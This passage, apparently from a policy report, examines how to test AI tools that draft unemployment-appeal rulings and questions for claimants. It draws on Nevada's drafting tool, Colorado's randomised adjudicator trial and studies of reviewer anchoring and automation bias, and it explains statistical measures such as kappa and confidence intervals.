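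Suppose 1,000 workers quit over safety, and 60 per cent of them had good cause. Of the 1,000, 900 complained to a supervisor directly. The other 100 speak little English and complained through a colleague who translated. The law counts both as complaints, but the model counts only the direct ones, so it denies all 100 workers who used a translator. It decides every other case correctly. A team of referees counts both kinds of complaint, but each referee gets one case in ten wrong at random.

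| | Shared model | Referees |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome if the case is decided again | 100% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 94% | 90% |
| Deserving workers who win, direct complaint | 540 of 540 | 486 of 540 |
| Deserving workers who win, translated complaint | 0 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

The model is more consistent and more accurate overall, but it denies everyone who complained through a colleague, so deserving workers who needed a translator always lose. A test that varies only the worker's name would miss this fault, because the model denies these workers whatever their names. Lowering the temperature to make outputs less random would not help either. Hu and colleagues found bias in more of the details they varied when outputs were less random, probably because noise had been hiding it.

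A second model might not catch the first model's error. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers but with the courts on only about half, so they may have made some of the same mistakes.

When referees disagree, a lawyer could show the Board of Review two opposite rulings on translated complaints and ask which is right. With a shared model, all the rulings on that point would match, and the error would look like settled practice. But if somebody did find the error, the agency could correct the tool once and rerun the old files to identify the 60 workers it had wrongly refused, which it could not do with a hundred random mistakes by referees.

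## What evidence would show that drafts are reliable

An agency has to decide what counts as a correct draft before it can measure how often its tool produces one. A reviewer can check whether a draft applied Nevada's 11-day limit correctly by counting the days, but a finding of good cause is much harder to check because two competent referees could hear the warehouse worker's appeal and lawfully reach opposite results.

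Even an open-textured standard has wrong answers. If a draft denies benefits because the worker never called the hotline, but doesn't address the blocked fire exit, the referee shouldn't sign it, even if denial is the better outcome. The referee also shouldn't sign a draft whose outcome nobody else in the office would have reached. A good test would catch both failures without penalising a draft for taking one side in a case that could go either way.

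### Possible yardsticks

Past decisions are the easiest standard to test drafts against, because an agency has thousands of closed files with known outcomes. DETR tested its tool on old appeals. But the officials who decided those files made mistakes, some of which the federal government measures. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains how trained investigators reconstruct a sample of unemployment claims from data they have verified. According to NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023), the investigators also do new fact-finding. In 2020, the national average rate of improper denials was 10.25 per cent for separation denials, which depend on why the worker left the job.

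Suppose an agency tested a tool on 1,000 past denials with that error rate. A tool that copied every denial would score 100 per cent and wrongly refuse about 100 people, while a tool that decided every case correctly would score about 90 per cent. Referees' rulings are probably more accurate than these first decisions, because the referee has heard the witnesses and because 2020 was a chaotic year for unemployment offices. But a test against those rulings would still reward a tool for repeating the referees' mistakes. An agency can at least check how accurate its own past denials were, because the federal government publishes an error rate for each state, as NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) explains.

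Other programmes may have worse records. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 per cent of food stamp denials are incorrect, although the official statistic it cites also covers procedural errors.

Past mistakes can also follow a pattern. The US Department of Labor's *Denied Claims Accuracy Pilot Project* suggested that adjudicators may wrongly take a weak earnings history as a sign that a claimant fails the other conditions too, such as having a good reason for leaving a job. If a model learned this error from old rulings, comparing its drafts with old rulings would count the error as accuracy.

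Nevada's tool is also harder to test because it searches a database of past appeal rulings. If testers run an old appeal without removing its ruling from the database, the search may return the answer. The problem would grow after launch, as drafts signed by referees joined the past rulings. In its award entry, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation says it expects referees' decisions and feedback to refine the AI in a continuing cycle. That may well improve the tool, but anyone who later tested it against recent rulings would partly be comparing its drafts with rulings it had helped write.

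An agency can instead ask its staff whether each draft is correct. Nevada's contract uses this measure. The measure's weakness is that the reviewers have already seen the draft, and it is easier to agree that an answer is acceptable than to reach the same answer independently.

Rehaag's study measures the difference between accepting a model's answer as reasonable and agreeing with it. He used a language model to sort Canadian refugee decisions, partly by whether the claimant had applied within a year of first entering the country. He then read a random 100 decisions in full and accepted all 84 of the model's answers about timing as reasonable. But in 11 of those decisions, he would have answered "unclear" where the model had answered "timely". He therefore accepted 100 per cent of the answers but agreed with only about 87 per cent. Rehaag was open about testing for reasonableness, a lenient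 standard that makes sense for borderline cases. The gap could be wider for good cause, where referees have more room to disagree reasonably.

Appeals are a more independent check, because the people who decide them have no stake in the tool. But claimants appeal very few rulings. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 denials are wrong and 4 per cent of claimants appeal, whether or not they have a good case. The Board of Review would see 40 appeals, four of them against wrong denials. If it reversed only those four, the office could report that 0.4 per cent of its denials had been overturned, although 10 per cent were wrong.

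Reversals as a share of appeals would be closer to the truth in this example, at four in 40. In practice, though, people who appeal are not a random sample. Some have lawyers or unusually strong cases, while others with equally strong cases give up. Some mistakes also survive review because, as *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* points out, a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Reversals can still show the agency where to look for problems, for instance if the Board kept overturning rulings about translated complaints.

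A blind expert panel avoids most of these problems. Several experienced referees who had no part in the original case would study the record and decide the case before seeing any draft. In Nevada they could watch the recording of the hearing. The tool has only the transcript, so this would also show whether it loses anything important by not seeing the witnesses. The panel is expensive, though, and its members will sometimes disagree.

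None of these methods necessarily examines the reasons in a draft, and Claude's judgment in the Polish examination showed that a largely correct result can rest on contradictory reasons. An auditor should therefore check every finding against the record and every citation against the law. Before opening the draft, the auditor should also list the facts that any decision would have to address, in order to catch omissions.

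Another model may not do this work reliably. In the Polish experiment, GPT-4o gave high marks to judgments that the human examiners had failed. Karp and colleagues report that GPT-4o's marks were fairly similar to the examiners' for language and differed mainly for law and logic. A current model would probably be a better examiner than GPT-4o, but an agency would have to show this by comparing the model's marks with those of human experts.

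Even a careful audit can't show that the outcome was right. In close cases, models have produced sound reasons for opposite outcomes on different runs, and each of those drafts might pass the audit. A panel and an audit therefore work best together.

### Nevada's 90 per cent

Nevada's contract set the pass mark at 90 per cent, as judged by state workers, though The Nevada Independent reports that the state wants the true rate to be a bit higher. The newspaper doesn't report how many drafts the test included or how staff chose them, and both make a large difference.

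Suppose staff pick 200 old appeals at random and approve 180 of the drafts, or 90 per cent. Another 200 appeals would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. For 180 out of 200, it runs from about 85 to 93 per cent. Approving 45 out of 50 would give the same rate but a wider interval, from about 79 to 96 per cent. For the whole interval to be above 90 per cent, staff would have to approve about 189 of the 200 drafts.

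A tool with a true accuracy of 88 per cent would pass the 200-draft test about one time in five. If the developers adjusted it after each failure and retested it on new appeals, it would have about an even chance of passing within three attempts, even if the adjustments did nothing. Reusing the same appeals would be worse, because the developers would have corrected the tool on those cases. DETR was right to fix the faults it found during its tests, but only appeals that were not used to make the fixes can show how well the tool works on new cases.

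The Polish researchers tuned their search system on questions from earlier examinations. GPT-4.1 scored 88 per cent on those questions with the system, but 74 per cent on the new 2025 paper. The new questions were probably harder, because GPT-4.1's score without the search system also fell, from 78 to 72 per cent. But that accounts for less than half of the 14-point drop. Chance may explain some of the rest, since the new paper had only 50 questions.

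The 90 per cent threshold also ignores who is harmed by the errors, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose that 80 of 100 claimants should lose and 20 should win, which is similar to the split in Oregon's first determinations on workers who quit. A tool that denied every claim would be right 80 per cent of the time. A tool that decided all 80 losing cases correctly but denied 10 of the 20 claimants who should win would meet the 90 per cent threshold, despite failing half of the people who deserve benefits.

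Cohen's kappa, named after the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the tool had issued the same number of denials and awards but distributed them at random. In this example, the tool denies 90 claimants and allows 10, while the right answers are 80 denials and 20 awards. By chance, a denial would meet a case that should lose 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time, and an award would meet a case that should win 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of the time. That makes pₑ 0.74, so

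κ = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table compares this tool with two others that also score 90 per cent, and with the rubber stamp.

| Errors in 100 cases | Agreement | Kappa | Deserving claimants who win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies 10 who should win | 90% | 0.62 | 10 of 20 |
| Denies 2 who should win, allows 8 who should lose | 90% | 0.72 | 18 of 20 |
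| Allows 10 who should lose | 90% | 0.74 | 20 of 20 |
| Denies everyone | 80% | 0 | 0 of 20 |

Kappa identifies the rubber stamp, but it understates how much the other three tools differ for claimants. On one widely used scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, which would include the tool that fails half of the deserving claimants. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the claimants should win and the errors fall evenly on both sides, 90 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. An agency should therefore publish the last column of the table alongside kappa.

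Rehaag's study shows the same effect with real data. Before using a small model on all the decisions, he compared it with a much stronger one on a random sample. The two agreed on timing in 91 per cent of cases. But of the 46 claims that the stronger model classified as late, the small one classified only 37, or 80 per cent, as late. Late claims were the subject of the study, so the lower figure mattered more. Rehaag also warns that the comparison shows only whether the small model can stand in for the stronger one, not whether either is accurate.

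### When the experts disagree

The kappa calculation assumed that somebody knows which 20 claimants should win. In a real test, the reference answers come from referees, and their disagreements with each other limit how closely a tool can agree with them.

If every appeal has a result that most referees would reach, and each referee independently reaches it 90 per cent of the time, then two referees will both reach it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of appeals and both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they will agree in 82 per cent. A tool that was as good as a referee and made its mistakes independently would also agree with a referee's blind decisions 82 per cent of the time. Even a tool that always reached the majority's result would agree with those decisions only 90 per cent of the time.

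If that office reported that its staff had approved 95 per cent of the drafts, the high figure would probably mean that approval was an easier test, not that the tool was better than the referees. A tool could also score above 90 against one referee by copying that referee's mistakes. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the agency measures how often its referees agree with each other on the same files. DETR does not appear to have published such a figure.

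If two panel members would allow benefits to the warehouse worker and one would deny them, the one may still have a lawful view, so a majority vote doesn't settle a close case. It makes more sense to separate the unanimous files from the split ones. Where the panel was unanimous, a different outcome in the draft counts as an error unless it rests on something the panel missed. The auditors accept either outcome where the panel split, and concentrate on the facts and reasons. The agency can then check whether the tool treats similar close cases alike.

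Referees can all agree and still be wrong, especially if they learned the same office habit. If they agreed that a complaint made through a colleague did not count as a complaint, a tool that made the same mistake would be marked correct. Including a legal aid lawyer or an adjudicator from another office on the panel would make shared mistakes less likely.

### Serious errors that are rare

Some errors, such as invented testimony or a missed exception for domestic violence, are so harmful that even a low rate matters. Suppose auditors read 300 drafts and find no serious errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1 per cent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A clean audit would be unlikely at that rate, but it would not rule the rate out by the usual two-sided 95 per cent standard, which requires a chance below 2.5 per cent.

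If auditors check n drafts and find no serious errors, the highest error rate still consistent with that result is about 3/n, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 100 serious errors a year in an office that issues 10,000 rulings. To show that the rate is probably no higher than 0.1 per cent, auditors would need to check about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors.

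The limit is much weaker for a situation that comes up only occasionally. If domestic violence was relevant in just 10 of the 300 files and the tool handled all 10 correctly, it could still miss the exception in about a quarter of such cases. Testers can avoid this by looking for more of these files or writing realistic ones.

Official statistics can look more precise than they are. A specimen audit report from the US Department of Labor, for a state labelled "ZZ", covers 131 of 29,674 separation denials. One of the 131 was improper, a rate of 0.76 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.48 percentage points either way. The lower end of that range is below zero, which is impossible, and the upper end is a little over 2 per cent. An exact calculation puts the upper limit at about 4 per cent, which would be more than 1,000 improper denials.

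### A test protocol

Before testing a drafting tool, an agency should write down what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. Suppose it assigns 10 penalty points to a wrongful denial, five to a wrongful award and one to a wrong citation. A tool with six wrongful denials in 100 drafts scores 60. One with two wrongful denials and eight wrong citations in 100 drafts scores 28, although it makes more errors. The weights are a policy choice. A wrongful denial can leave someone without rent money, while a wrongful award costs the benefit fund and may leave the claimant in debt if the agency seeks repayment. The agency should publish its weights before it sees the results, then publish the count for each kind of error so that people who disagree with the weights can recalculate the scores.

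The next step is to choose the files. A simple random sample would contain mostly ordinary cases. Route Fifty quotes a DETR official who says that a very simple determination takes 15 minutes to write, while one with several witnesses and exhibits can take a day. A tool could do well on the simple cases and badly on the complicated ones, and still have a good average. According to the US Department of Labor, state agencies already take separate samples for different kinds of denial in the federal audit. For appeals, there could be separate samples for quits, misconduct and late filings, with extra files where testimony conflicts, an exception applies or the claimant used an interpreter.

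Rehaag did something similar when he checked the model's answers. His random sample of 100 decisions included only eight the model had classified as late, so he drew another 25 from that group. Across all of the questions in the random sample, he judged 292 of 293 answers reasonable, with an interval of 98.1 to 100 per cent. For late claims, he judged 32 of 33 reasonable, with an interval of 84.2 to 99.9 per cent. The raw rates are almost the same, but he had much less evidence about late claims, the group that mattered most.

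Oversampling changes the overall average, so the agency has to weight the results to match the real mix of cases. Suppose it tests 150 appeals that should lose and 150 that should win, and the tool gets 147 and 120 of them right. The raw score is 267 out of 300, or 89 per cent. In an office where 80 per cent of appeals should lose, the expected score would be 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80, or about 94 per cent. The agency should report the 98 and 80 per cent figures alongside the 94, because the tool gets one in five of the appeals that should win wrong.

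The agency should also report results by issue and by group, with a confidence interval for each. If 30 files involve an interpreter and the tool gets 27 right, its true accuracy for claimants who use interpreters could be between about 74 and 97 per cent. A range that wide is a reason to collect more files before concluding that the tool is fair to people who speak little English.

The tool should go through a shadow run before any referee relies on it. Referees decide new appeals as usual, and the tool drafts a ruling for each one that they don't see. Nobody loses benefits because of a bad draft, and because the appeals are new, the tool can't find the answers in its database. The panel then studies the cases where the draft and the referee disagree. It also needs a random sample of the cases where they agree, because both may be wrong.

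This takes a lot of staff time, but the tool may soon make up for it. If three panel members each spent three hours on 300 files, the total would be 2,700 hours. DETR's figures imply that the tool saves about two and a half hours on an average appeal. If that is right, the office would recover the time after 1,080 rulings, slightly fewer than Oregon's first-level appeals office issued in November 2025. If the savings are much smaller, the agency has less reason to buy the tool.

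The shadow run tests the tool alone, but claimants receive the ruling the referee signs. The next stage is to randomly assign appeals to referees with and without drafts, under the same deadlines, and have the panel assess both sets of rulings blind. Comparing the new rulings with old ones is not enough. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues found that an AI tool's questions to claimants and employers seemed better than those staff had sent in the past, but the tool brought no measurable gain over staff working without it in the same trial.

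A passing result applies only to the version the agency tested. Google or DETR may replace the model, change the instructions or add rulings to the database. After each change, the agency can run its test files again and look first at the drafts whose outcome has changed. Some outcomes will change by chance. When Rehaag ran the same model twice with identical settings, its answers about timing matched in only 94 per cent of decisions. The agency should also run the old version twice to see how much variation is normal, and include some new files so that the developers can't tune the tool to a familiar set.

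A change in the law requires new test files, because the old answers may now be wrong. Canadian adjudicators used to weigh both a refugee claimant's delay in applying and the reasons for it. In March 2026, Parliament replaced this with a rule that a claim made more than a year after first entry cannot go to the refugee tribunal, whatever the reason for the delay. A tool that screened claims by searching earlier decisions would find thousands of pages about when a delay is excusable, and could keep applying the old standard.

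## A randomised trial with Colorado benefits adjudicators

Colorado's unemployment adjudicators often need more information from a worker or an employer before they can decide a claim. The state tested a language model that drafted questions they might ask but did not draft decisions. Magesh and colleagues published the trial in March 2026. It was a joint project of the US Department of Labor, the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment (CDLE) and Stanford University's RegLab, which builds and tests technology for government. One of the researchers is Amy Perez, the former official who commented on Nevada's tool.

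The questions an adjudicator asks can shape the decision. In the warehouse case, the worker's claim form might mention short staffing and safety in a single line. An adjudicator who asks what was blocking the fire exit, and whom she told, will have a very different record from one who asks only for her last day of work. In an early blog post about the project for the Department of Labor, Zeichner, Perez and colleagues described the project as help with "non-discretionary" parts of the job, such as sorting claims by how much fact-finding they need, but choosing what to ask takes more judgement than that kind of work.

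### From topics to questions

The researchers watched adjudicators work and found that many kept their own spreadsheets of stock questions, which they copied into the case system and edited to fit the claim. The tool replaces this routine with two models. The first reads the worker's claim and the employer's reply and suggests topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions. The second model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. The adjudicator therefore makes a choice before any draft exists, whereas a referee in Nevada receives a complete ruling. The suggested topics may still influence that choice.

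To train the question-drafting model, the researchers needed examples of instructions paired with good questions. CDLE's records contained plenty of questions but no instructions, because its adjudicators had never used such a model. The researchers therefore had larger models read real questions and write an instruction that could have produced them. They used only claims handled by adjudicators whom managers had named as among the most experienced, and had a large model tidy the wording. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's LLaMA 3 8B on 46,000 of these examples. The tool therefore imitates the questions experienced staff asked, but its training did not take into account whether those questions led to correct decisions.

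The model was small, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). CDLE required claimants' data to stay inside its own secure computing environment, which ruled out commercial models that run on a vendor's servers. An agency can run an open-weight model on machines it controls because the developer publishes the parameters.

### Eight adjudicators and 200 old claims

The trial used 200 past claims, so nobody's benefits depended on it. The claims came from a pool of 94,279 in which the worker had quit. Four of the eight adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. That should have produced 800 drafts, but one adjudicator was promoted partway through and did not finish, which left 788.

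Each adjudicator had ten claims a week. The researchers randomly assigned each adjudicator to start with or without the tool, and everyone switched weekly. This let the researchers compare each person's work with and without the tool. Comparing two separate groups would have taken far more people than CDLE could spare, because adjudicators differ so much from one another.

Six reviewers from CDLE's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one to send. They made 1,598 comparisons among four kinds of questionnaire: those written by adjudicators with the tool, by adjudicators without it, and by the model alone, and those CDLE had sent when the claim was live. Asking for a preference meant that the researchers didn't have to define a good questionnaire, but it couldn't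 show whether either of the two was good enough.

### No time saved and no detectable gain in quality

Adjudicators with the tool finished a draft 4 seconds sooner on average. The p-value was 0.8, which means that if the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 80 per cent of the time. These figures imply a margin of error of very roughly half a minute either way, so a saving of several minutes per draft is very unlikely. The tool seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick, but on complicated ones, editing used up the time the model had saved.

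Questionnaires averaged 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). The researchers had worried that the tool would make it too easy to send claimants unnecessary questions, but adjudicators asked for more information in 87 per cent of claims whether or not they had the tool.

| Questionnaires compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool against adjudicator without | 750 | No detectable difference | 0.37 |
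| Adjudicator with tool against model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool | below 0.001 |
| Model alone against historical | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31% | 0.1 |
| Adjudicator without tool against historical | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% | 0.001 |

The trial mainly tested whether adjudicators wrote better questions with the tool than without it, and the reviewers saw no clear difference. With only eight adjudicators, the trial could have missed a small gain. Weekly switching may also have hidden part of any gain, because an adjudicator who learned from the tool to ask about safety complaints could keep asking about them in the weeks without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with the effects of repeated use. It recommends giving some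 people the tool throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop at staggered times, which would have been hard to do with eight people.

Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged 22 per cent of the time and discarded almost all of it 1 per cent of the time. Reviewers thought the adjudicators' edits improved the drafts. Magesh and colleagues therefore found no evidence of automation bias. This is encouraging, but the adjudicators had no backlog to clear and knew they were in a trial, and nobody planted mistakes in the drafts to test whether the adjudicators would catch them.

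### How a buyer could have gone wrong

The adjudicators' survey answers alone would have made the tool look worth buying. All eight found it useful, six said they would use it regularly, and five rated its questions very good or excellent. Only half thought it saved them time, so a buyer who asked specifically about time would have had some warning.

Agencies often have little evidence about an AI tool beyond their staff's opinions of it. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that when 3,549 staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 73 per cent said it improved the quality of their work. They may well have been right, but Colorado's adjudicators were also pleased with their tool, and it did not measurably improve their work.

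Satisfied users can also miss plain errors. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article for which members of the Colorado team tested state unemployment chatbots, reports several. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a worker must have earned one and a half times the wages of their best quarter. It then told a hypothetical worker whose best quarter was $3,000 that $7,000 was not enough, although the threshold was $4,500. A real claimant might have been satisfied with that answer and given up on the claim.

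Reviewers preferred the model's questions to those in past questionnaires by 54 per cent to 31, but they also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the old ones, by 56 per cent to 26. If CDLE had simply introduced the tool and compared new questionnaires with old ones, it would probably have credited the software with an improvement that its staff could also achieve unaided. The model's lead over the old questions was also uncertain, because it rested on 90 comparisons and had a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

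Publicity for the trial has obscured its result. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, a page by Arnold Ventures, one of the funders, describes "a tool that speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial found no speed-up in drafting and did not measure how long decisions took. The project has also won a national award, but Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool* reports that the organisers thought its commitment to evaluation set it apart.

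### Why the staff did better than in the past

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why unaided adjudicators beat the old questionnaires, and the data fit all of them.

One is expertise. The eight adjudicators were relatively experienced, and CDLE did not choose them at random. If they were better than average, the tool might do more for ordinary or new staff. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. In its experiment, 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits answered difficult questions about food stamp rules. Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right, and suggestions that were at least 96 per cent accurate raised this by 27 percentage points. These caseworkers help people apply for a dozen or more programmes and can't be expert in all of them, so they had more to gain than Colorado's specialists.

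Working conditions could also explain the improvement. The adjudicators had no backlog, and the prototype put the relevant parts of each claim in one place. If the layout made the difference, CDLE could get some of the benefit by redesigning its screens, without AI. If the lack of pressure did, the tool might be more useful in a crisis, when staff are rushed and many are new.

The last possibility is the Hawthorne effect, in which people work differently because they know they are being studied. In that case the old questionnaires are a better guide to everyday work, and the tool might raise the standard after the researchers leave. But adjudicators might also edit its drafts less carefully once nobody is checking.

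The best test of the expertise explanation would compare each participant's trial drafts with questions the same person had sent before. The design prevented this because the researchers excluded claims that any of the eight participants had originally handled.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. This is too generous, because the reviewers in their trial preferred the questions of unaided adjudicators to those of the model alone.

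### The two adjudicators it seemed to help

The tool may have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker adjudicators. Two participants said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their aided drafts (p below 0.001, from 96 comparisons). The pair's questionnaires were clearly worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the difference disappeared when they used it. The tool made no detectable difference to the quality of drafts by five others, who said it helped in this way only rarely or sometimes.

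However, the 96 comparisons involve only two people's work, so the result may not hold for other adjudicators. The researchers also formed the groups from a survey taken after the adjudicators had used the tool, so they may have picked out the pair for whom it happened to work. They suggest that the tool helps less experienced staff, but they grouped participants by their opinion of it, not by experience. A new trial could settle this by recruiting both new and experienced adjudicators and recording their experience at the start. It should also follow the claims to a decision, since two adjudicators can ask the same questions and still disagree about good cause.

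### Full decisions and newer models

The trial can't show whether the tool would reduce the rounds of follow-up or make decisions more accurate, because no claimant answered its questions and nobody decided a claim on the answers. It is even weaker evidence about full draft rulings, since a false finding can lose a claimant the benefit, whereas an unnecessary question takes a claimant a few minutes to answer.

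Current models are far more capable than LLaMA 3 8B and would probably write better questions, but a model asked for a decision may not notice that a question is needed. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the same lab worked with CDLE to test this. They wrote 250 questions about Colorado unemployment law and left out one to four facts needed for the decision in 56 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM answered 84 to 90 per cent of the complete ones correctly, but on average recognised only 15 per cent of the incomplete ones as incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68 per cent of the incomplete ones, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

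Telling GPT-5.2 to withhold a decision when information was missing raised its score on incomplete cases from 30 to 90 per cent, but cut its score on complete ones from 85 to 68. Afane and colleagues did better by splitting up the task. Their system lists what the law requires, marks which requirements the file addresses, then reviews the list and decides only if no critical gap remains. It scored 89 per cent on both kinds of case, though real files are messier than these invented ones. In the warehouse case, such a system should flag the conflict over how many times she complained. That would help an adjudicator who can still send questions, but a referee whose record has closed has to decide anyway, on the burden of proof if necessary.

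No later trial appears to have randomly assigned agency adjudicators to work with or without full machine drafts. Studies of other public work have had mixed results. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment in financial regulation, AI raised the quality of answers by 17 per cent on a document task and lowered it by 12 per cent on a data task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checking default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant does not respond, were faster and more accurate with an AI assistant.

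In the largest trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT, an assistant for legal research and drafting judgments, with training in its use. Another received JudgeGPT with only general training, and the third received general training alone. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that JudgeGPT with suitable training raised the number of cases resolved by 6.3 per cent, with no obvious drop in quality. These judges have no support staff, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, and Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. Colorado's adjudicators needed help much less, since they were working through old claims with no backlog.

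## What happens when an official reviews a draft

A referee who reviews a machine draft can go wrong by signing a bad draft or by making a good one worse. A good measure of review therefore needs to include both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, as Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence*. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, complains that the state's rules tell lawyers to review AI output carefully although hardly anyone has measured how well careful review works. A few recent experiments have begun to measure this.

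### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues' July 2026 study of default judgments is the experiment closest to a tribunal's work. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. Only 6 per cent of defendants in these cases respond, so if staff miss a defect, probably nobody else will raise it. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each of the more than a dozen legal requirements they have to check.

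Officials miss a good deal when they review drafts. An audit of 188 files in which the court had granted judgment found that 4 per cent had a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, that should have prevented the judgment. In 10 per cent, the court should have awarded the creditor less money.

The assistant in the study runs on GPT-4.1, the model that failed the Polish examination. For each requirement, it extracts relevant passages, discards any quotation it can't find in the file, and recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with the passages attached, but it doesn't write a ruling.

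The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real files, with up to ten minutes per file. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across requirements, than students working alone, and they were about 26 per cent faster. The table covers 204 file reviews in each group.

| Defect | Caught alone | Caught with assistant | Sound files rejected alone | Sound files rejected with assistant |
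|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should stop the judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18% | 9% |
| Should reduce the amount | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 7% | 9% |
| Needs an amended filing | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 31% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer files that were sound. They also caught more of the excessive claims, but there were too few of the most serious defects to conclude much about those.

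The students also corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, though they sometimes accepted one where students working alone got the answer right. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than students working alone or the assistant alone, but their lead over the assistant was small enough to be due to chance.

These results may not apply to decisions about good cause. The assistant helped most when students had to find a date or a balance in about 55 pages, and errors about the balance fell by 62 per cent. Tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and the gain on that task was smaller and statistically uncertain. Deciding whether a blocked fire exit justified quitting takes even more reasoning, and quoting the file cannot settle it.

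The students also had better working conditions than the court's staff. Judging from the reported times, students with the assistant spent a little over four minutes on seven requirements, about as long as the court's attorneys spend on a whole file. Everyone in the study worked from a checklist, which may have helped by itself. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample of 92, although six had defects that should have stopped the judgment.

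### Anchoring and automation bias

A referee who reads a full draft ruling may see an answer before reaching their own. This can cause anchoring, in which a figure or answer seen first pulls a person's judgment toward it. Anchoring can affect even a careful reader, whereas automation bias leads people to check too little.

A pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), measures the two separately. Participants estimated a percentage without help, then again after seeing an AI prediction. The study defines anchoring as

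|final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

where "own" is the unaided estimate. A score of 0 means that the person ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its figure. Suppose a Nevada referee would have set a penalty of six weeks for misconduct, reads a draft that proposes 12, and settles on ten. The score is 4 / (2 + 4), or about 0.67. Ten weeks is lawful, so the Board of Review would have little reason to object, but the worker loses four extra weeks of benefits because of what the referee read first.

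The study counts a case as automation bias only if the person's own estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the final answer was wrong. An office can't calculate either measure unless its referees record their own view before they open the draft.

Judges are susceptible to anchoring. A Thomson Reuters article describes an older experiment in which anchoring affected the decisions of 167 federal magistrate judges. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an unusually tempting anchor because it looks like a lawyer's work. This is a commentator's opinion, but experiments on other tasks suggest the same.

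In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help. Seeing the assistant's verdict made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Seeing only the evidence the assistant had found helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, so the verdict seems to have caused the harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used hard questions on which the model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong, so they were not good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

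Neither experiment involved professionals signing a complete text in their own name. The nearest evidence on that comes from medicine. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, as epocrates reports. All but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. Three-quarters of the doctors nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

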